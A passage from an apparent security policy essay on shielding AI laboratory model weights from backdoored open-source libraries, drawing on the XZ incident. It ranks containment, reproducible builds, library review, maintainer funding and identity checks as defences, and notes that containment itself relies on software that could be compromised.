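Most of the money should then go into limiting what a corrupted library can reach. The laboratory should run as little outside software as possible on machines that hold weights, isolate the rest, block incoming connections from the internet and cap outgoing traffic. These limits don't depend on recognising a malicious contributor, so they remain useful however long the attacker has waited.

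Building from repositories and comparing the results comes next, because XZ shows how it could have helped. The laboratory can start with the libraries in its login and model-serving systems. Those libraries also deserve independent review, and the maintainers of the smaller projects deserve funding. Alarms about unusual contributors can help reviewers choose which releases to read first. Identity checks come last, since a laboratory can't impose them on most volunteers and a capable state could pass them.

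The weakest point is the reliance on containment, which lacks published tests and itself depends on software. A machine that limits outgoing traffic may run Linux and have its own login service. If that service contained a backdoor like the one in XZ, the attacker could log in and remove the limit. Using different software for the limits would reduce this risk, but the laboratory would first have to know which libraries the two systems share, and its list of dependencies is probably incomplete.
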